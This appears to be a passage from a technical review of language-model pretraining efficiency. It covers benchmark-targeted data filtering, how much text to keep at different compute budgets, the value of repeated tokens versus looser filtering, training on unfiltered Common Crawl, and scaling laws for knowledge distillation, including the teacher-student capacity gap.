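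To measure the saving, the researchers trained over 500 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, on 11 datasets. For each dataset and benchmark, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the correct answers and then a curve that converts this loss into accuracy. From these fits they calculated how much compute it takes to reach the same accuracy by training on each dataset, for budgets between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs.

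BETR had an average compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data across ten standard benchmarks. The 2.1 combines multipliers of 1.8 on a RefinedWeb-style pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, where language models had rewritten 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens. The unfiltered data had already been through basic cleaning, so the multipliers don't include any compute saved by that cleaning.

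The table gives multipliers over unfiltered data on the RefinedWeb-style pool. A value below 1 means that the filter increased the compute needed.

| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | BETR aimed at these ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
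| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Average accuracy on all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filters help most when the relevant knowledge sits in particular documents, as with school science. Nearly any text gives practice in working out what a pronoun refers to, so no filter helps much with that.

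Much of BETR's lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from targeting the same benchmarks used to evaluate it. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the lead shrank to about 1.2-fold on this pool and 1.6-fold on Nemotron-CC.

Choosing data to match a narrow set of benchmarks can also weaken a model's other skills. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the 39 other benchmarks. On the RefinedWeb-style pool, the model whose data matched the ten standard benchmarks averaged 44.2, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text, while the DCLM-Baseline model averaged 46.3. On symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic, the targeted model scored 20.8 and the unfiltered model 22.5. On Nemotron-CC, the targeted model beat the unfiltered one but still trailed DCLM-Baseline. So a filter with a multiplier of 4.7 on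 one set of tests can have a multiplier of about 1 on another.

In an extreme case, a model trained only on text resembling WinoGrande did very well on that benchmark but scored 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Successful filters can select mostly different documents. DCLM-Baseline and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks performed almost equally well on both sets of tests, but only 32% of the documents they selected were the same.

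### How much of the text to keep

Keeping the top 10% is a convention. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained models on the top 3%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, and the best choice changed with the budget. The strictest filter won below about 10²¹ FLOPs, but 10% did better around 10²². They summarise the trend, for compute-optimal training, as

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25},$$

where $F$ is the best percentage of tokens to keep and $C$ is the training budget in FLOPs. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, $C^{0.25}$ is 100,000, so $F$ is 4%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share by 1.78, which gives 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. The formula reaches 100% when $C^{0.25}$ is 2.5 million, or at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Beyond that budget, a developer should not filter at all.

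That endpoint is not a reliable forecast, because it is more than 6,000 times the largest budget in the scaling runs (about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs) and the curve is based on only four filtering rates. The RefinedWeb-style pool gave a different formula, $6\times10^{-3}\,C^{0.14}$. Under that formula, the share kept is only 10% at 10²³ FLOPs and doesn't reach 100% until around 10³⁰, far beyond any training run so far. Mizrahi and colleagues say another type of curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%.

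Model size seems to affect the best share of text to keep more than compute alone does. When model size was fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best percentage of Nemotron-CC to keep grew only as $0.26\,D^{0.13}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this formula gives 13%, while the compute-optimal formula gives 35% for the same budget. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that large models can learn from noisier but more varied text, while small ones need a stricter selection.

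Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear one after allowing for noise. They attribute the disagreement to Mizrahi and colleagues' reliance on extrapolation. This objection is fair for the figures at 10²³ FLOPs and above, but Nait Saada and colleagues' runs were too small to settle the matter. Their largest run trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. It used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, just short of the budget at which the 3% filter stops being best. Across their range, the formula predicts a rise from only about 2% to 7%, which noise in the benchmark scores could easily hide.

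Evidence also conflicts on whether small experiments can identify the best filter for a large model. Li and colleagues ranked ten datasets using 7-billion-parameter models and got similar rankings from smaller models, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 variants of Common Crawl and found that the ranking depends on scale and on whether compute or data is scarce. They measured loss on various validation texts instead of benchmark accuracy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

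When Ardalani and colleagues fitted scaling laws to filtered web text, filtering changed both the exponents and the constants, but stricter filtering did not consistently improve the exponents. One exponent rose when they removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled text, and rose again after they removed duplicates. The fitted exponents were also closely correlated with the constants. This often happens when different combinations of the two fit the data about equally well, so the exponents are of little use for predicting results at budgets outside the measured range.

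Mizrahi and colleagues' models give more direct evidence that a strict filter helps less as training tokens increase. With 140 billion tokens, the model trained on BETR's selection from the RefinedWeb-style pool scored 6.3 points higher on the ten benchmarks than the model trained on unfiltered text. With ten times as many tokens, the lead was 3.2 points. The lead may have narrowed partly because both models were approaching the maximum score on some benchmarks.

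Strictly filtered text also runs out sooner. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is about 630 billion tokens, so a training run of several trillion tokens would need repeated text or a looser filter.

### Data's share of overall efficiency progress

Patel and Han estimate a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025. The data gain includes changes in collection and text extraction as well as filtering. They picked a representative public dataset and model recipe for each year, then trained combinations of them at budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

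Multiplying the 12-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from model recipes would give 44-fold, but the measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The credit therefore can't be divided in a unique way. Giving data its full 12-fold leaves only about 1.25-fold for the recipes, while giving the recipes their full 3.7-fold leaves about fourfold for data.

Patel and Han warn that their data gain may not carry over to large models. A compute-optimal model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs has only about 300 million parameters, which leaves little capacity to spare for useless text. Many improvements to model recipes matter mostly in large runs, where they keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Both effects would make data look more important in small experiments than it is at the frontier. But small experiments also hide the advantage newer datasets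 get from their size. A compute-optimal run at 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs only about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply, while a much larger run would have to repeat that dataset many times.

These results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy ones, mostly multiple-choice. On these, The Pile did much worse than the smaller and older OpenWebText, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal opinions help little with such questions. The Pile might do better than OpenWebText on a coding test. Patel and Han also had to extrapolate to get the multiplier for The Pile, as they did for one of the model recipes.

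The figure for model recipes is probably less certain than the one for data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to fit one accurately. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty for model recipes to exceed their error bars.

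Estimates of total progress are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would compound to about 47,000-fold over six years, compared with Patel and Han's 15-fold. But the yearly rate is very uncertain. Patel and Han cite a lower estimate of threefold a year from the same lead author, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.

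The difference can't be credited to data, because benchmark scores for released models reflect everything their developers did, including new architectures, better optimizers, reinforcement learning after pretraining, and training on the outputs of larger models. Patel and Han's experiments include only pretraining, and most of their datasets are different selections from the same Common Crawl.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Finding those improvements also takes compute, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments now dominate the cost of developing a model, rather than the final training run. Testing data filters can take substantial compute too. Mizrahi and colleagues trained eleven models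 of about 7 billion parameters to test what happens when BETR aims at one benchmark at a time. Together, those models took about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, more than half of what Li and colleagues used for their final model.

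## When good text runs out: repeating it or loosening the filter

A strict filter saves compute only while the text it keeps lasts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 41 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so the model would see each of them about eleven times. RefinedWeb's looser rules keep about 31 trillion tokens of the same pool, which is nearly enough for a single pass. Once the best text runs out, a developer can repeat it, with less gain each time, or add worse text that the model has not seen.

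### What a repeated token is worth

Most early large language models saw each document once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition costs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They treat repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. With $U$ unique tokens and $R$ epochs, the effective amount is roughly

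$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + 15\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/15}\right)\right].$$

Four epochs on the same text count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 count as 10.5. No amount of repetition counts as more than 16 epochs of fresh text. The common rule that developers can use text about four times and gain almost as much as from fresh text comes from these figures.

The increase in loss looks small because loss changes slowly with data. Under the corrected scaling law, a model of that size would also have 0.5% higher loss if it saw 149 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion. The 134 billion repeated tokens were therefore about as useful as 105 billion fresh ones, or 78% as many.

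*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured this value directly by finding how much fresh text gives the same loss as each repeated run. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in a second epoch were worth 87% to 102% of fresh ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. These figures are probably low for a well-tuned run, because Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, a standard technique that limits memorization by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step.

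Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also has a structural flaw. It allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, whereas in practice the loss can start to rise as a model memorizes its training text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the usual scaling law. In its simplest form, their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

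The penalty for repeating text grows with the number of extra epochs and with parameters per unique token, so repetition harms a large model more than a small one. This changes how a developer should use a fixed compute budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best model under the older formula has 950 million parameters and trains for seven epochs. Under the new law, in a version with more fitted constants, it has 2.2 billion parameters and trains for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 19.3.

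Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique text is fixed, but not when it grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other partly because some held the amount of text fixed and others let it grow.

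The penalty also depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut $P$ by about 70% in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated data needs smaller batches than usual. Comparing repeated good text with fresh, lower-quality text is therefore unfair if both runs use settings tuned for a single pass.

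### Repeated good text or fresh worse text

The trade-off first became clear in models that match images with captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter, used to build the LAION dataset, keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points ahead of the one trained on unfiltered data on 18 tasks. The model trained on unfiltered data was ahead beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the other had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times.

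Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a power law whose exponent decays. Error falls with the number of samples seen, $n$, as $an^{b}+d$, where $b$ is negative and is further from zero for better data. On the $k$th pass over the same data, the exponent shrinks to

$$b_k = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the half-life, the number of repetitions that halves the exponent. For the best tenth of the pairs $b$ was −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. After four epochs, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best. The best share to keep therefore rose with the length of training, from 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples to 20% for runs of up to 350 million and 30% beyond that. These thresholds don't carry over to language models, because image-caption training compares each pair with many others and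 so extracts more from a dataset than its size suggests.

Language models still learn well from good text when it is repeated. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens each. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one epoch of RefinedWeb, which had ten times as much text, provided they raised the weight decay. With the default setting, the repeated run scored 48.9 on a 22-task average. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3, against 55.0 for a single epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text. However, if data is much scarcer than compute, they expect heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline to do worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb.

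Fang and colleagues also point out that a developer doesn't have to repeat every document equally often. DCLM-Baseline already contains many near-copies, which made up 83% of one large version. Removing them before drawing a training sample lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 22 tasks from 44.4 to 41.7, because pages with many copies on the web tend to be better. In a test with scarce text, they included up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones. The resulting model scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for a model trained on a smaller set of top documents, each used about three times.

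In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into six quality bands and fitted a law that predicts performance from the mixture, the amount of repetition and model size. They then used it to search for the best balance between repeating good text and loosening the filter, given a source of 500 billion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the law predicts that the best mixture takes 99% of its text from the top fifth of the source. At a trillion training tokens, that share falls to 78%, and the next fifth supplies almost all the rest. Even then, the model would see the top 5% of the source about 16 times. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the predicted share from the top fifth is still 99%.

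So a larger budget and a larger model both favour a looser filter, but under this law the filter loosens slowly. The law could not have favoured raw text, because Liu and colleagues required each band to supply at least as much training text as the band below it and fitted the law only to mixtures that left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

### Training on the whole pool

Mohri and colleagues test the extreme case of using no filter. They compare datasets by the lowest loss that training on each can reach with any model size and any length of training. Since nobody can train many times over on the full 240-trillion-token pool that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl, they draw random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from it and filter those. This reproduces, at a smaller scale, the scarcity a developer would face with the full pool and far more compute.

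They trained standard dense transformers with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tuned the weight decay and the number of training steps. The main comparison uses the smallest pool and five filters, all from the DCLM pipeline.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of the pool | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
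| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those, after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The measure is the average loss on three clean datasets: a filtered web corpus, educational pages and synthetic textbook-like passages. This should favour the filters, since none of these datasets resembles raw Common Crawl.

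The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets with little compute, as earlier work on filtering would suggest, but the best with the most compute. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the pool overtook all five filtered sets after enough training steps, and it did so earlier in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37. Scores on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

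The filtered sets perform worse because a large model eventually has little left to learn from them. After many epochs on RefinedWeb's 87 million tokens, it begins to memorize, while the pool still contains text it has seen only a few times. Much of that text is poor, but some is useful, and a large model can evidently learn from the useful part without the rest doing much harm.

A 15-million-parameter model has the opposite problem, too little capacity. More text does little for it, and any capacity it uses to predict spam and broken markup is unavailable for ordinary prose. Mohri and colleagues see no sign that training on the pool will ever overtake the four looser filters at this size. They judge this from the shape of the curves, because the loss was still falling when they stopped at 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool.

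DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage with only 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of it, more than RefinedWeb had, and the pool still performed better. The disadvantage is partly real, because a filter that keeps 2% of the web leaves far less text to train on.

### Random strings and shuffled words

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. They made the first by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random. They made the second by shuffling the words within each of a set of other Common Crawl documents. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was text in the original pool.

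The 15-million-parameter model did worse with every amount tested of either kind. Larger models narrowed the gap, and with random strings, which contain nothing to learn about language, their results came close to those from the pool. Adding 20% random strings helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorization.

At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled documents except the largest beat the plain pool after about 11 billion training tokens. By then, the model trained on the plain pool was on its 16th or 17th pass, so adding very poor new text worked better than continuing to repeat good text. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", even when its sentences make no sense.

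The model with shuffled text had no advantage in one case, when Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on only the first token of each document. Nothing comes before the first token, so the model has no context for distinguishing a normal document from a shuffled one, and its prediction has to allow for both.

### Why capacity decides the outcome

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this behaviour. The data comes from several tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs never overlap, so each input's task can always be identified. The trained model is a linear map of limited rank, so it can pass information through only a fixed number of independent channels. Each task needs at most one channel.

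If there are enough channels for all the tasks, the best solution gives each task what it needs. Predictions on the useful tasks are then exactly as good as they would be without the junk, and the only remaining error is unpredictable noise. If there are too few channels, the best solution keeps the patterns that would add the most to the overall error if dropped, so common junk can displace a useful but rarer task. A filter helps a small model because removing the junk frees a channel.

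The argument explains why size matters, but it assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many steps a model needs. It also assumes the inputs are separable. The first-token test violates that assumption, and the damage appears exactly where the argument implies it should.

False text is also a problem, because a document claiming that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like an ordinary document about France, and more capacity would only help a model learn the error. In a second mathematical model, Mohri and colleagues show that filtering improves an answer only if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. They then searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. On astronomy questions they found an average of 2.03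 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones, and in all four subjects supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one. This brief check used topics with rare, easily searched keywords and doesn't cover subjects on which false claims are common. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model trained on everything may learn some errors.

### From 10 billion tokens to all of Common Crawl

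The small-pool results matter only if they hold at full size, and raw text needs more epochs to beat filtered text as the pool grows. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw 670-million-token pool needed about one epoch to beat the best loss it could reach on RefinedWeb's selection. It needed about three epochs with a 2-billion-token pool and about ten with a 10-billion-token pool. A larger pool leaves more text after filtering, and a model of fixed size takes longer to exhaust it. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb's selection on the smallest pool but shows no sign of doing so on the largest. Larger models need far fewer epochs, so the model has to grow along with the pool.

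Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to make a forecast in two ways. In one, they fixed training length at 600 tokens per parameter, worked out for each model size the pool size that would put the crossing point there, and fitted a power law between pool size and compute. In the other, they did the same with the number of epochs fixed at four. Extended to the full 240 trillion tokens, both fits give about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite and ten times the 2030 figure in a forecast they quote.

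The agreement between the two lines is only limited evidence for the forecast. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, 600 tokens per parameter means a model of about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool about 42 times, while four epochs means a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Each line is based on at most five model sizes and extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. The forecast also compares raw text with only one filtered dataset, RefinedWeb. A more strictly filtered dataset would run out sooner, and a better one of similar size might last longer.

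BETR's formula gives 100% as the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Nemotron-CC is already filtered and partly rewritten, so keeping all of it is still far from keeping the raw web. The formula also assumes single-pass training, in which the filtered text never runs out and a looser filter helps only by adding variety. Nait Saada and colleagues, who found no clear trend in the best share to keep, also kept enough text to avoid repetition. For the RefinedWeb-style pool, BETR's formula reaches 100% near 10³⁰ FLOPs. This matches Mohri and colleagues' forecast only by coincidence, because their forecast is for when raw Common Crawl beats a selection roughly equivalent to that whole pool.

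For budgets near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the practical choice is between a strict filter and a moderate one. Four epochs of DCLM-Baseline would supply a compute-optimal run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and four epochs of RefinedWeb's 31 trillion tokens would supply one of about 5 × 10²⁷. Filtering still saves compute in this range, though a strict filter saves less as repetition makes its text less useful. Past the crossing point, filtering saves no compute, because training on the filtered text levels off at a higher loss than training on the pool, and more compute on that text would not close the gap.

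Several common practices could move the crossing point. Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, may be less stable on raw text. The study also used no synthetic data, though adding it could make good text last longer and delay the point at which raw text wins. It included no post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and its pool predates most AI-generated web pages. Full-size Common Crawl contains a larger share of duplicates than a small random sample, so its token count overstates how much new text it holds.

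The experiments also gave every document in a dataset the same weight. A developer who keeps the whole pool can show the model the best documents more often, as Fang and colleagues did on a smaller scale, and this might work better than either filtering the pool or weighting all of it equally. The experiments show that discarding text eventually does more harm than good, but they don't establish how often a model should see the text that a good filter would have kept.

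## Distillation from a larger model: its gains, its cost and where they end

Unlike filtering and repetition, distillation keeps the training text the same, but it replaces the next-token target with the probabilities of a larger teacher model. The student then needs less text to reach the same loss, perhaps half or a third as much. But distillation doesn't lower the loss that a model of a given size can eventually reach, and the teacher can easily use more compute than the student saves.

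### What the other tokens add

Suppose a text reads "She poured the coffee into the" and continues with "cup". "Mug" would also have made sense, "sink" is less likely, and "carburettor" is implausible. Ordinary training rewards the model only for "cup", so the model needs many similar passages to learn how likely the alternatives are. A good teacher model supplies those probabilities at once.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on the labels, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and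 98.6% after they raised its built-in score for "3", which had been too low. It could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

Such probabilities may be as low as one in a million, too small to affect the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distribution. A network's last layer produces a score, or logit, $z_a$ for each option $a$, and the probabilities at temperature $\tau$ are

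$$p_a(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ the student's and $x$ the token that actually came next, the distillation loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\big[-\log q_x(1)\big]+\lambda\,\tau^2\Big[-\sum_a p_a(\tau)\log q_a(\tau)\Big].$$

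The first bracket is the ordinary loss, the second is the student's cross-entropy against the teacher, and the mixing weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for softer targets, which shrink the gradients by about that factor.

Busbridge and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on language models and got the best students at 1, which means no softening. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because a sentence usually has many valid continuations, which the teacher's unsoftened probabilities already show, whereas a picture of a digit has one right answer. They also found that any $\lambda$ above about 0.5 worked nearly as well as the best value, unless the teacher was particularly weak, so in their main experiments they set $\lambda=1$ and trained students on the teacher's outputs alone.

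### Less noise, but the teacher's errors

At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the student's logit on token $a$ is the student's probability $q_a$ minus the target. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. These targets average out to the true probabilities over many occurrences of the same context, but each one is far from them, so each training step moves the weights partly in a wrong direction. A teacher's target $p_a$ doesn't have this noise, but it includes the teacher's errors. Training on more text averages out the noise in ordinary training but doesn't correct the teacher's errors.

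In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) prove a benefit of distillation for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression. Their teacher uses all the input features and predicts the average label exactly, while the student can use only some of the features. Training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same final student. In linear regression, for example, fitting the full set of features first and then the smaller set gives the same answer as fitting the smaller set directly. But training on the teacher's predictions reduces the noise in the gradient by at least as much as the noise in the labels. If the labels are nearly certain, distillation gains almost nothing.

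To check this on language, they sorted web text by how unpredictable its tokens were. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on each portion as the teacher, then two small GPT-2s, one with the teacher and one without. The distilled model reached the same loss in fewer steps on every portion, and its advantage was largest on the least predictable text. The comparison counts only the student's steps and leaves out the teacher's compute.

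Some noise remains even with a perfect teacher. In the theorem of Xie and colleagues, it comes from the features that only the teacher uses. A student that can't use those features can't account for the changes they cause in the teacher's predictions from one example to the next, so the changes act like random noise. This is one way a teacher's extra features could hinder its student, although the theorem covers only a single, perfect teacher.

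### Three sets of training runs

To find out how much a teacher helps and when, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the dataset, so the student's text was new to the teacher. A student's loss may depend on four quantities: its own size and tokens, and the teacher's size and tokens. No single series of runs can separate them all, so the team combined three:

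1. They trained six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For each teacher they fixed the student's training budget at four levels and varied how it was split between size and tokens. These runs measure the effect of the student's size and text under a given teacher.
2. They fixed four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the teachers instead. Within each of four teacher budgets, some teachers were large and briefly trained and others were small and trained for longer. These runs separate the teacher's size from its training.
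3. They paired ten teachers with students of five sizes, each trained for at least four different lengths. These runs cover the widest range of mismatches between teacher and student.

In the second set, the students' losses fell on one smooth curve when the team plotted them against the teacher's loss. A large, briefly trained teacher and a small, thoroughly trained one with the same loss produced equally good students. This makes sense, since a teacher affects the student only through its outputs. But two models with the same average loss could still make different errors, and all these teachers shared one design and one dataset. For a teacher trained on code, for example, loss alone might not be enough to predict the student's loss.

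### The law for the student's loss

The fitted law gives the student's loss $L_S$ from the teacher's loss $L_T$ and the student's parameters $N_S$ and tokens $D_S$:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

$\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. It comes from a separate scaling law that the team fitted to 73 ordinary runs. The other letters are constants fitted to 697 distillation runs.

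The formula gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus the gap between them. The last bracket is the usual penalty for having few parameters and few tokens. With unlimited amounts of both, the gap disappears and the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors.

The middle bracket compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the student could reach alone. It is close to 1 when the teacher is far better and drops steeply as the two losses approach each other, because a student can imitate a model of its own level quite closely. With the fitted constants, extra text helps mainly by lowering $\tilde L_S$, which shrinks this bracket. It has little direct effect through the last bracket, where the token penalty for a 1-billion-parameter student is already less than a thousandth of the size penalty at 100 billion tokens.

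A better teacher therefore has two opposite effects. It lowers the first term and widens the gap.

### The capacity gap

When the second effect is larger, a better teacher produces a worse student, which is called the capacity gap. According to the two fitted laws, a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens would reach a loss of 2.240 on its own. A teacher with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, whose own loss is about 2.02, would bring the student to 2.205. A teacher of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, takes a hundred times as much compute to train as the smaller teacher and has a loss of about 1.74, but its student would reach only 2.220. The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 1.98, only slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter model.

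These differences are small, and the laws are accurate only to about 1%, or 0.02 at this level. The larger teacher is also well outside the range of the experiments. But the experiments showed the same pattern directly. As the teachers got better, the students improved, levelled off and then got worse.

Earlier researchers had mostly described the gap in terms of size. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger image models were often not better teachers, though stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They based this ratio on two families of small models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.9 billion tokens.

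That rule applies less broadly than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning its teacher, so students with larger teachers also lost a larger share of the network. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the problem is a teacher that is too good or a student that has lost too much in pruning. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the compute-optimal amount of training, because larger teachers then have lower loss. In general, either enlarging a teacher or training it for longer can open the gap.

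The best teacher also depends on how long the student trains. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that, for the same student, a small teacher was better in short runs and a large one in long runs. The law implies the same, since more training lowers $\tilde L_S$ and therefore the loss of the best teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the gap depends on the student's training budget as well as on parameter counts. The gap also appears in on-policy distillation, where the student trains on text it has generated. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar cap on how strong a useful teacher can be.

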